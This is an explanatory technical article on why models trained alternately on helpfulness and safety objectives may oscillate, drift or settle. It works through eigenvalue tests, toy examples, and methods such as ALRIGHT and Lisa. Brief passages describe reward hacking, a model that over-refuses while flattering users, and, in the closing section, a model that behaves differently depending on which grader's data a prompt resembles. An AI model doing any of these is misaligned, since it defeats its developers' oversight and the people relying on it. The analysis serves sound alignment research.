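# Oscillation and cycling when training alternates between conflicting alignment objectives

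## How training takes turns, and the four ways it can end

A language model trained on conflicting objectives in turn may oscillate or cycle, meaning that it keeps returning to earlier behaviour instead of settling. In the simplest case, batches of helpfulness training alternate with batches of safety training. The helpfulness batches make full answers more likely, while the safety batches make refusals more likely where an answer could do harm. Dangerous and innocent requests often share their wording, so each batch partly undoes the one before. For example, a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix may get a full answer after one batch and a refusal after the next. After a few hundred turns, the model may have settled on one way of handling the question, or it may still be switching between answering and refusing when the developer stops training.

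Objectives conflict when no single setting of the model fully satisfies all of them. Helpfulness and safety seem to conflict at least in part. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), scoring models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements did not reliably come close to models trained on only one kind. For language models that act as agents, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that gains in either helpfulness or safety went with losses in the other across all the training set-ups (R² = 0.77). The paper leaves open whether the cause is the training method, too little data or the goals themselves.

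Post-training, which is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus, often alternates between objectives, though the turns are longer than in the simple picture. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes training on conversational examples, then reinforcement learning, then more training on examples, then a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. *ACLArena* (2026) treats post-training as a series of capability stages followed by a safety stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model in separate stages for instruction-following, human preferences, long documents, code and software engineering, among others. Instruction-following took about 180 steps and human preferences about 30. A *phase* is a run of consecutive steps on one objective before training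 switches to another.

In pipelines like these, most objectives get only one or two phases, which leaves little room for a repeating cycle. *Lisa* (2024) proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that alternates more often, switching between runs of safety steps and runs of steps on the user's own data. Some recent recipes alternate less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes developers who train a specialist model for each domain and then train one final model to imitate them all.

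### The training methods

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability, π(y|x), to each possible response y to a prompt x. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of example responses, so the policy learns to imitate them. This works less well for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that there is rarely one correct response to imitate in these cases, and that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

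A *reward model* turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each response a number r(x, y), and its training rests on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring the first of two responses depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no fixed zero.

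*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the policy against those scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this can go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model π₀, typically the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise is

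average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses, and is zero when the two models agree. The best policy under this rule makes each response's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each 50 per cent, and the reward model puts one of them 1 point ahead. With β = 1 the best policy chooses it 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1 the other response keeps a chance of about one in 22,000. A large β ties the policy to its starting point, and a small one lets even a slight lead in score decide almost everything.

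The penalty is one example of *damping*, which is any force that makes swings shrink. Yang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero in several stages but used a small weight of 0.03 in the human-preference stage to protect the model's abilities in other domains.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same best policy without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete. The policy can therefore learn directly from a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, by making this loss small:

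−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] ).

DPO trains one set of weights, while RLHF trains two, the policy's and the reward model's. In RLHF, the possible outcomes depend heavily on whether the reward model ever changes in response to the policy.

### Three arrangements

With *shared weights*, two losses train the same model. For example, a developer might run DPO on a helpfulness dataset and then on a safety dataset. Neither dataset changes in response to the model's behavior, so both objectives stay fixed as the model trains.

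When there are *two learners*, each has its own weights and reacts to the other. For example, when a program writes attacks and a model learns to resist them, every improvement in one changes the other's task. Their updates are *alternating* if each learner computes its update after the other has applied its own, and *simultaneous* if both compute their updates from the same old state and apply them together. Training can settle with one kind of update and not the other.

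In a *data loop*, one learner's outputs become the other's training data. The policy writes responses, people compare them, the reward model retrains on the comparisons, and the policy retrains against the new reward model. One full pass is a *round*. The learners influence each other too, but with a delay, and only through the responses the policy writes. Once the policy stops producing a response, people no longer compare it with others, so an error in the reward model's score for it can persist.

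### Four outcomes

A *compromise* is a state in which the helpfulness phase pushes the model one way and the safety phase pushes it back by the same amount, so the combined updates leave it unchanged. To detect a compromise, a developer can save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at the same point in every turn. If training is settling, successive checkpoints get closer together and the helpfulness and safety scores level off.

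*Cycling* means repeatedly returning to earlier states, either by circling a point or by moving back and forth between two points. When a model cycles, its refusal rate rises, falls and rises again by similar amounts, and a checkpoint resembles one from several turns earlier more than it resembles the checkpoints in between.

*Drift* is steady movement away from the intended goal, without return. The model gets further and further from the starting model, and some quality that isn't measured in any phase, perhaps factual accuracy, slowly gets worse.

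*Exploitation* means scoring well on one objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In reinforcement learning, this is usually called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using loopholes in a reward to reach undesired outcomes while still earning a high reward. Its examples include agents that leave a game early to avoid negative rewards. A sign of exploitation is that the training score keeps rising while an independent measure, such as fresh human judgements, stalls or falls.

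These outcomes can overlap. Liu and colleagues mention drift and exploitation together, since a policy that moves far from its fine-tuned starting point may do so by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Exploitation can also be stable. A policy that refuses anything alarming and otherwise flatters the user might score well on both safety and helpfulness, and then stop changing.

Cycling is easy to confuse with noise. Scores go up and down in every run because the training batches and test prompts are random samples. A larger test set reduces the noise from test prompts but doesn't affect a real cycle. In a cycle, refusals peak, then the penalty on refusals peaks, then refusals reach their low point. Repeating the run with different random batches produces the same sequence at roughly the same pace. But random variation between batches can also sustain a cycle that would otherwise die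 out.

Cycling is also easy to confuse with forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new, which can happen once and never reverse. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), the model's average margin in favour of the harmless response (β times the difference of log-ratios in the DPO formula) was 0.925 after DPO on harmlessness. DPO on helpfulness then cut it to 0.707, a loss of 24 per cent. In the opposite order, the helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 69 per cent. Each run had two phases, so each shows one fall. Showing cycling would take at least four phases, with the margin recovering in the third and falling again to about the same level in the fourth.

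Even a single switch between objectives does not always weaken what the model learned earlier. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that safety training survived later helpfulness training, but notes that the helpfulness training may simply have been weak. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found the more usual loss of earlier skills when a model learned chat and mathematics one after the other. It also found that training on one domain could limit how much the model later gained on the next. If earlier phases leave a model less able to learn, later turns will not have the same effect as the first.

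Yang and colleagues noticed that benchmark scores fluctuated during training and traced some of the fluctuations to particular stages. Preference training could weaken instruction-following, and some of the training on automatically checkable tasks shortened the model's reasoning and could make it worse at mathematics. They added a stage in which the model learned from its strongest earlier checkpoint in each area. This looks like forgetting followed by repair, which can happen without a cycle.

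### The eigenvalue test

Suppose a compromise exists, and the system starts a small distance away from it. Write the deviation as a list of numbers, one for each weight that can change (with two learners, the weights of both). One full turn of training produces a new deviation, and for small deviations the turn acts approximately as multiplication by a fixed matrix M:

new deviation ≈ M × old deviation.

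If a turn has two halves, M is the product of the matrices for the halves. After k turns, the original deviation has been multiplied by M^k, so whether training settles depends on whether repeated multiplication by M shrinks the deviation.

The eigenvalues of M determine how a deviation changes over repeated turns. Each real eigenvalue λ has a direction in which M only rescales the deviation, multiplying it by λ after one turn and by λᵏ after k turns. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair has a plane in which M rotates the deviation as well as rescaling it. The size of a complex eigenvalue is √(a² + b²).

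| Eigenvalue | Deviation over successive turns | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | shrinks from one side |
| 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 | moves away without return |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | jumps from side to side, shrinking |
| −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | jumps from side to side, growing |
| complex, size below 1 | turns and shrinks | circles inwards |
| complex, size above 1 | turns and grows | circles outwards |

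*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) states the rule as a theorem. If every eigenvalue has size below 1, training that starts close enough to the compromise converges to it, and over k steps the error shrinks at least about as fast as the largest size raised to the power k. An eigenvalue of size above 1 rules out convergence. If all the eigenvalues have size exactly 1, the test can't determine whether training converges, as *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) notes, because the outcome depends on effects the matrix leaves out.

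A small example has two learners, a policy and a judge that scores it. Let p be how much more cautious the policy is than at the compromise, and q how much more heavily than at the compromise the judge marks down refusals. An over-cautious policy makes the judge harsher on refusals, and a harsher judge makes the policy less cautious. With simultaneous updates, let one turn be

new p = 0.9p − 0.3q
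new q = 0.3p + 0.9q,

so that M has the rows (0.9, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Start with a policy that is too cautious by 1 and a judge at its balanced setting. The pair (p, q) then runs through (1, 0), (0.90, 0.30), (0.72, 0.54), (0.49, 0.70), (0.23, 0.78) and (−0.03, 0.77). After five turns the excess caution has gone. The judge's extra harshness has not, so the policy carries on past the compromise and becomes too permissive.

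The eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i, with magnitude √0.90 ≈ 0.95. The two learners circle the compromise once in about 20 turns, by which time about 36 per cent of the deviation is left. The damping comes from the 0.9s on the diagonal, since each learner on its own would lose a tenth of its deviation every turn. The 0.3s, which have opposite signs, cause the *rotation*, the part of the update that moves the system around the compromise rather than towards it.

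Doubling both learners' step sizes changes the rows to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvalues then have size exactly 1, so the system circles for ever at a constant distance. With any larger step it spirals outwards. Without rotation, the original step could grow almost twentyfold and the deviation would still shrink. Mescheder and colleagues show that when the rotating part of the update is q times as strong as the damping part, the largest safe step is smaller by a factor of 1 + q² than it would be without rotation. Here q is 3, so the factor is 10. If there is no damping at all, as when one learner pushes the product xy down and the other pushes it up, simultaneous steps of any size fail to converge.

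The order of updates also affects how quickly training settles. If the judge in the original example updates after the policy, using the new value of p, the second row of M becomes (0.27, 0.81). The size of the eigenvalues drops from 0.95 to 0.90, so the same two learners settle about twice as fast with the same step size.

Circling of this kind needs more than one loss. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the eigenvalues around a minimum of a single loss are real, so plain gradient steps do not rotate. Jumping from side to side, however, can happen without any conflict between objectives. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, a step of size η multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηS. Once S exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the deviation changes sign and grows with each step. *Understanding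 Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) reports that in real networks the jumps grow at first, but the curvature then adjusts and hovers around 2/η, so training oscillates without blowing up. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes the gradient components along the sharpest directions as changing sign from one step to the next in this regime. A score that flips at every step may therefore reflect only a large learning rate on one objective.

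The test has other limits. It compares the system with itself only at the same point of every turn, so when phases are long, a model can reach the same state at the end of every safety phase and still swing widely between the end of one phase and the end of the next. Detecting this swing requires measurements after both phases. The test also doesn't measure whether the compromise is any good, so it cannot detect exploitation. Finally, it holds only near a compromise, and a drifting run may have none nearby.

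For a language model, M would have billions of rows, so nobody writes it out. Berard and colleagues, working with much smaller image generators, estimated only the largest eigenvalues. They also used a test for rotation that takes less computation because it needs only gradients. They drew a straight line from an early state of training to a late one and measured the angle between that line and the update at points along it. The angle flips as the line passes the end point if the update mostly pulls towards that point. An update that mostly rotates stays at right angles to the line, except for a bump close to the end.

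### The last model and the average model

The *last iterate* of a run is its final model, and the *average iterate* is the average of all the models the run passed through. The two end up in the same place when training converges, but they can differ greatly when it circles. In the example with the doubled step, the policy's caution swings forever between 1 above the compromise and 1 below it. Over a long run, its average approaches the compromise, at zero, while the last iterate stays as far from it as the starting point was.

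Many convergence results for games cover only the average of the iterates, but developers deploy the last one. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) explain in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that using the average is impractical because it would require storing every past version of a large language model and running all of them to produce a response. If a run is cycling, the step at which the developer happens to stop determines whether users get a cautious or a permissive assistant.

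Averaging the weights of a few checkpoints into one network takes comparatively few resources. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* lists a version of this, blending the models from before and after RLHF, among the remedies for forgetting. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, because a network's response probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. The blended model therefore need not behave like the average of the original policies. The difference is slight when the checkpoints are all close to a compromise, but it may be larger after wide swings.

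## One model trained in turn on two datasets

When one model is trained alternately on helpfulness and safety, each phase moves its weights towards a fixed target, whereas two separate learners can make each other circle a compromise. An example with a single weight shows how far the model swings between phases.

### A lasting swing

Call the weight w. Suppose the helpfulness dataset favours w = 1 and the safety dataset favours w = −1, with the losses

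helpfulness loss = (w − 1)²/2
safety loss = (w + 1)²/2.

They add up to w² + 1, which is smallest at w = 0, so the compromise lies halfway between the two targets. A gradient step of size η on the helpfulness loss closes a fraction η of the gap between w and 1. After K such steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is

c = (1 − η)^K.

A safety phase of K steps does the same to the gap between w and −1.

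Now suppose the model enters a helpfulness phase at −s and leaves it at +s. The gap to the target was 1 + s and is now 1 − s, so 1 − s = c(1 + s), which gives

s = (1 − c)/(1 + c).

The safety phase carries the model back from +s to −s, and the swing repeats for as long as training lasts. Every run ends up in this swing, wherever it starts, because each step multiplies the distance between two runs on the same schedule by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the initial difference is left after 500 steps. Phase length changes the width of the swing but not the rate at which runs converge.

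| Steps per phase, K | c | s | Sum of the losses at each switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1.97 |

Very short phases come close to training on the summed loss. One helpfulness step followed by one safety step turns w into

w − η(w − 1) − η(w + 1) + η²(w − 1).

Without the last term, this would be a single gradient step on the sum. The last term appears because the safety step starts where the helpfulness step ended, and its coefficient is 0.0001 when η = 0.01. As long as ηK is well below 1, s is roughly ηK/2, so a developer can narrow the swing by shortening the phases or lowering the learning rate. At 100 steps per phase, cutting η from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts s from 0.46 to 0.05. Reducing the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run also narrows the swing.

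When phases are long, the model ends up fitting whichever objective it was trained on last. With 500 steps per phase, it ends at about −0.99 if the run stops after safety training and at about 0.99 if it stops after helpfulness training. A developer who tested only after safety phases would measure about −0.99 every time and miss the swing to 0.99 in between.

### Why two datasets do not make the model circle

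When the two losses are quadratic and training uses plain gradient steps of moderate size, the model moves back and forth rather than around the compromise, even if it has many weights.

Let the matrices A and B hold the curvatures (second derivatives) of the two losses, and suppose that both losses curve upwards in every direction. A step on the first loss multiplies the deviation by I − ηA, where I is the identity matrix. A full turn, meaning one phase on each loss, multiplies it by

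M = QP, with P = (I − ηA)^K and Q = (I − ηB)^K.

Here the deviation is the distance from the point the swing returns to at the end of each turn. If η is below 1 divided by the largest curvature, P and Q only shrink the deviation. Each matrix has its own set of perpendicular directions along which it multiplies the deviation by a number between 0 and 1, so both are symmetric and positive definite.

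The product QP need not be symmetric. But a change of coordinates leaves eigenvalues as they are, and

P^(1/2) M P^(−1/2) = P^(1/2) Q P^(1/2),

which is symmetric and positive definite. So the eigenvalues of M are real, positive and below 1. From one turn to the next, the deviation shrinks without rotating or changing sign.

The argument fails for three losses because a product of three such matrices can have complex eigenvalues. For example, a model might have two weights and three losses, each with its own line through the compromise, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Each phase leaves the part of the deviation along its own line unchanged and shrinks the perpendicular part to a tenth. The eigenvalues of a full cycle are then about −0.001 ± 0.032i, so each cycle rotates the deviation by roughly a quarter of a circle and shrinks it to about 3 per cent of its size. The path spirals inwards because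 no phase can lengthen the deviation.

The argument fails with momentum, even for a single loss. If each step adds 0.9 of the previous movement, the eigenvalues in a direction with curvature S are complex whenever ηS lies between about 0.003 and 3.8, so the weights overshoot the minimum and come back. With one loss the oscillation dies out, because the eigenvalues have magnitude about 0.95. Switching between two losses of very different curvature can in principle make the oscillation grow, if the switches come at certain intervals. Most language-model training uses optimisers of this general kind. AdamW, used in *Lisa*'s experiments, keeps running averages of past gradients. Unless the developer resets them, these averages still include some of the helpfulness gradients when a safety phase begins.

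Real losses aren't quadratic, so their curvature varies from place to place. Each step in a phase can therefore multiply the deviation by a different matrix, and the product of these matrices can rotate it. If the losses are convex, small, plain gradient steps never move two runs further apart, so the model can't spiral outwards. Non-convex losses may have several resting points, and a long phase can carry the model from the region around one to the region around another. Conflict between two fixed datasets is therefore not enough to cause sustained circling, which would point to the optimiser or the shape of the losses.

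### When one setting satisfies both objectives

Alternating between long phases makes a model oscillate indefinitely only if the objectives conflict. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the helpfulness data require a + b = 1 while the safety data require b = −1. Starting from (0, 0), a long helpfulness phase moves the model to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point where a + b = 1. A long safety phase then moves it to (0.5, −1). The next two phases move it to (1.25, −0.25) and (1.25, −1). At the end of successive safety phases, a + b falls short of 1 by 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The model is approaching (2, −1), which satisfies both requirements, even though each phase trains on only one objective.

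The weight a also shows why the last objective doesn't override all the earlier training. Safety training has no effect on a, so a keeps the change made by helpfulness training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in small reinforcement-learning agents. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in an 8-by-8 maze. Twelve agents learned a single goal. Another 96 learned one goal for 3 million steps and then a second goal for 3 million more. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

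The most recent goal wasn't the only influence on the agents' preferences. They still somewhat preferred features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, such as the shape, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it and left their preference for the new feature weaker than it would otherwise have been. As a result, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young predict these preferences with a model in which each stage projects a few hidden variables onto a plane. The jumps between requirements in the example above have the same geometry. The agents went through at most two stages, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the older preferences would survive many alternations.

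### Choosing the objective at random

The clearest theoretical case for frequent switching comes from Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. The two objectives there are DPO on preference data and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, which developers usually run one after the other. The analysis treats the language model as a softmax over linear scores, which is exact if training changes only the final layer. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the desired balance:

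mixed loss = λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss.

The first theorem is that, for some datasets, one DPO phase followed by an equally long SFT phase leaves the mixed loss above its minimum by a constant amount, for any λ and any phase length. In the single-weight example, a long phase towards 1 followed by a long phase towards −1 leaves the model at −1, where the average of the two losses is 1, compared with 0.5 at the compromise. Longer phases don't close this gap, because they only bring the model closer to −1.

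The theorem's proof constructs such datasets, which shows that they exist but not that every pair of datasets behaves this way. Fernando and colleagues describe the sequential method as oscillating between the two optima, but the algorithm they analyse switches datasets once, so their result about the gap concerns forgetting rather than oscillation.

Their remedy, called ALRIGHT, picks the objective afresh at every step. With probability λ the step uses a batch of preference data, and otherwise a batch of example answers. On average, the update is then exactly a gradient step on the mixed loss. Under the same linear assumption, a second theorem bounds the expected excess loss after T steps by a constant times

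log T / √T.

This expression is about 0.092 after 10,000 steps and 0.014 after a million. The bound applies to the last iterate, unlike many guarantees for games.

The step size in this theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, since w would never settle if the step size were fixed. In the example, if a fair coin chooses between the two losses and η stays at 0.01, w keeps moving around the compromise with a standard deviation of about 0.07, because several steps in a row may favour the same objective. Strict alternation with one step per phase keeps w within 0.005 of the compromise. Random choice simplifies the mathematics and allows any balance λ, but it adds noise.

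Alternating uses fewer computing resources than computing the mixed loss directly. Preference pairs and example answers have different formats, and standard software has to hold a separate computation in memory for each when the losses are mixed. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, mixing increased running time by over 50 per cent and GPU utilisation by over 35 per cent compared with sequential training, while ALRIGHT added very little.

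Fernando and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on a public set of human preference comparisons and a set of answers written by GPT-4. They measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from the preference dataset, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The three figures in each cell of the table are for λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or for the matching split of training time in the sequential runs.

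| Method | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Mixed loss | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

The gain in win rate over sequential training is large, at 18 to 31 percentage points, but the MMLU results are much less convincing. The paper says that both new methods consistently beat the baselines, but ALRIGHT scores slightly below sequential training at λ = 0.5, and MAXRIGHT scores below it at λ = 0.25. Most of the differences are a point or two, and the paper gives no error bars for the scores.

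### Choosing the objective by its current loss

MAXRIGHT, the other method in the table, chooses the objective at each step by comparing the two losses instead of flipping a coin. It measures how far each loss is above the lowest value that separate training can reach, multiplies the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the objective with the larger result. In the single-weight example with λ = 1/2, it would train towards 1 whenever w is negative and towards −1 whenever w is positive, so w would stay within about one step of the compromise. On Pythia-1B, MAXRIGHT ended closer to the ideal point, where both losses are as low as separate training could make them, than the other methods did.

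Evaluating both losses at every step takes a lot of computation, so a lighter version evaluates both only every k steps. In between, it updates the recorded gap only for the objective it is currently training and keeps the old value for the other. At k = 1,000, Fernando and colleagues saw large oscillations in the two losses, too many SFT steps and a final model far from the ideal point.

The outdated figures can explain the oscillation. Suppose safety training, which moves w towards −1, has just ended at w = −0.2. The recorded safety gap is small because it dates from when safety training stopped. Helpfulness training, which moves w towards 1, continues until the helpfulness gap falls below that outdated figure, which happens only once w has passed +0.2. By then the true safety gap is much larger, but the algorithm updates the recorded figure only when it returns to safety training. This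 time w has to pass −0.2 before the safety gap drops below the recorded helpfulness gap. Each swing goes slightly further than the one before, until the next full comparison corrects both figures.

The matrix argument above assumes a fixed schedule, so it doesn't rule this out. When the schedule depends on measurements of the model, it becomes part of a feedback loop, and a delay in that loop can cause oscillation even if both datasets stay the same. A developer who uses occasional evaluations to choose between safety and helpfulness for the next training phase is running a slower version of the same loop.

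### Holding the two phases together

The defence *Lisa* alternates long phases of safety training with long phases of training on a customer's own data, some of which may be harmful. The main experiment used Llama-2-7B. The customer's task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and 10 per cent of the customer's examples were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious requests that a moderation model flagged as unsafe.

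The researchers varied how they split 1,000 steps between the two phases. They then repeated the comparison with an extra penalty that ties the phases together.

| Safety steps / customer steps per turn | Harmful score, plain alternation | Harmful score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 / 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 700 / 300 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| 300 / 700 | 46.4 | 39.6 |
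| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 |
| 0 / 1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 |

Under plain alternation, the harmful score rises as customer steps replace safety steps. Most of the rise has already happened at an even split. The single-weight example gives a similar shape, with the customer's data in the role of the helpfulness dataset and η = 0.01. If each turn ends with 100 customer steps, w finishes at 0.27. It finishes at 0.90 after 300 customer steps and at 0.99 after 500. Beyond that there is almost nothing left for further customer steps to undo. (Training can also adjust the balance between safety and other goals as it goes along, by raising a weight on safety whenever the model breaks a limit.)

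*Lisa* attributes the worse scores to "excess drift", the distance between the weights at the end of one phase and at the end of the next. Elsewhere in this subject, "drift" usually means movement without return, so "distance between switching points" is a better name. The distance was smallest for the 900/100 split, which also had the lowest loss on the safety data.

But distance can't be the whole explanation. In the single-weight example, the 900/100 and 100/900 splits put the switching points equally far apart, about 1.27. The weight swings between −1 and 0.27 under the first split, and between −0.27 and 1 under the second. The splits differ in where the swing lies and at which end training stops. With real losses the distances may differ too, but a developer can't conclude from a short distance alone that the final model is safe.

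The penalty in *Lisa* keeps each phase close to the point where the previous phase ended. Optimisation researchers call it a *proximal term*. With f for the safety loss and h for the loss on the customer's data, a turn consists of two minimisations:

u = the point that minimises f(u) + (ρ/2)|u − w|², with w from the previous phase
w = the point that minimises h(w) + (ρ/2)|w − u|², with the new u.

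A larger ρ ties the phases more tightly. Each line lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the single quantity

f(u) + h(w) + (ρ/2)|u − w|².

The first line adjusts only u and the second only w. So if each phase runs to its minimum, the method minimises a single function of the two models, adjusting one model at a time. Neither phase can then raise the function's value, so the method can't cycle through states with different values.

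Training can still settle into alternating between two points. In the single-weight example with ρ = 1, starting at w = 0, the safety phase moves the weight to −0.5 and the customer phase moves it to 0.25. The next turn moves it to −0.375 and then 0.3125, and over further turns the two points approach −1/3 and 1/3. In general the limits are ±1/(1 + 2ρ), so ρ = 10 narrows them to about ±0.05. A larger ρ also slows convergence. Each turn leaves a quarter of the deviation from the limits at ρ = 1, but 83 per cent at ρ = 10.

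The convergence theorem in *Lisa* is compatible with this remaining oscillation because it bounds the size of ∇f(u) + ∇h(w), a sum of two gradients taken at different points. In the example at ρ = 1, the safety gradient at −1/3 is 2/3 and the customer gradient at 1/3 is −2/3. Their sum is zero, as the theorem guarantees, but the gradient of the summed loss at the final model is still 2/3. The model reaches the compromise only if u and w are equal, which happens only in the limit of large ρ when the objectives conflict.

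The theorem requires ρ to be larger than L, a bound on how quickly the gradients change. It also relies on the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which limits how flat a loss can be near a stationary point and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Depending on how flat the loss is, convergence takes finitely many turns, proceeds geometrically or follows a slower power law. The requirement on ρ is not always necessary, since in the example L is 1 and the method converges for every positive ρ.

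In the experiments, a stronger penalty generally made the model safer. With 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps per turn, the harmful score fell from 49.0 without the penalty to 40.9 at ρ = 1 and 36.3 at ρ = 10. Accuracy on the film reviews fell from 95.4 to 94.5 per cent. The gradient of the summed loss, measured at a single point, came close to zero for the larger values of ρ, whereas under plain alternation it fell and then rose. The paper reports harmful scores of both 48.4 and 49.0 for plain alternation at this split, in separate comparisons, so differences of less than a point probably mean little.

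A further comparison separates the effect of alternation from that of the penalty. Averaged over different shares of harmful data, from none to 30 per cent, the harmful score was 48.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, 46.1 for alternation alone, 32.5 for the penalty alone with no safety data, and 39.6 for the two combined. The reduction therefore came mainly from the penalty, and adding safety phases to it raised the harmful score. But the safety phases restored accuracy on the customer's task, which was 87.0 per cent with the penalty alone and 94.8 per cent with both. Accuracy was probably lower with the penalty alone because it keeps the model near its safe starting point, which hampers learning of any kind.

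The combined method reduced accuracy less consistently on school mathematics problems. Llama-2-7B solved 17.9 per cent of them after training with the combined method and 22.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The figures for the smaller OPT-2.7B were 2.4 and 6.6 per cent. Mistral-7B did better with the combined method, solving 28.0 per cent against 24.3 per cent.

### Protecting some weights, or combining the gradients

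The proximal term treats all weights alike. *Hybrid alignment training*, a method from 2024, also alternates, between instruction-following and human preferences, but penalises changes more heavily in the weights that matter most to the other objective. It adapts an older technique, elastic weight consolidation, whose penalty has the form

Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight before the switch and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the earlier objective is to it. With a single weight this is just a proximal term and leaves the same kind of swing. It can do better when the objectives depend on different weights, as in the example with a and b, because the new phase can then move the weights that the old objective hardly uses.

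The older technique did badly as a baseline in *Lisa*. Its average harmful score of 42.9 was better than that of plain alternation, but accuracy on the film reviews fell to 18 per cent. That baseline had no safety phases, and its penalty may have been too strong, so the result is weak evidence about hybrid alignment training. It does show how a penalty can protect one objective by preventing the model from learning the other.

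*Conflict-averse gradient descent* computes both objectives' gradients at the same weights at each step, instead of alternating between the objectives. It averages the two gradients, then searches within a set distance of the average for the update that most helps whichever objective would gain least. Researchers developed the method for models that learn several tasks at once and have since adapted it to language-model alignment.

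Suppose the gradients of two losses are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. If the update may differ from the average by up to half the average's length, the best choice is about (0.86, 1.64). A small step against that lowers both losses, trading some of the first loss's larger reduction for a reduction in the second.

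The single-weight example has no such sideways move. Between −1 and 1, every change helps one objective and hurts the other, so the method can only take smaller steps towards the same compromise. It removes the swing because it computes both gradients from the same state, but it can't remove the conflict. It also has to compute both gradients at every step, which ALRIGHT avoids.

### Behaving according to the expected grader

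So far, the model has behaved in the same way whichever dataset a prompt came from. If it can tell the datasets apart, it can satisfy both without any compromise. Give the single-weight example a second weight, so that behaviour is a + b on prompts that look like helpfulness training and a − b on prompts that look like safety training. The losses become

helpfulness loss = (a + b − 1)²/2
safety loss = (a − b + 1)²/2.

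From (0, 0), a long helpfulness phase leads to (0.5, 0.5), and a long safety phase then leads to (0, 1). Both losses are now zero, so later phases change nothing. Checkpoints would show no oscillation and no forgetting. Yet a dangerous request that resembled the helpfulness training examples would still get the behaviour that the safety data were meant to remove.

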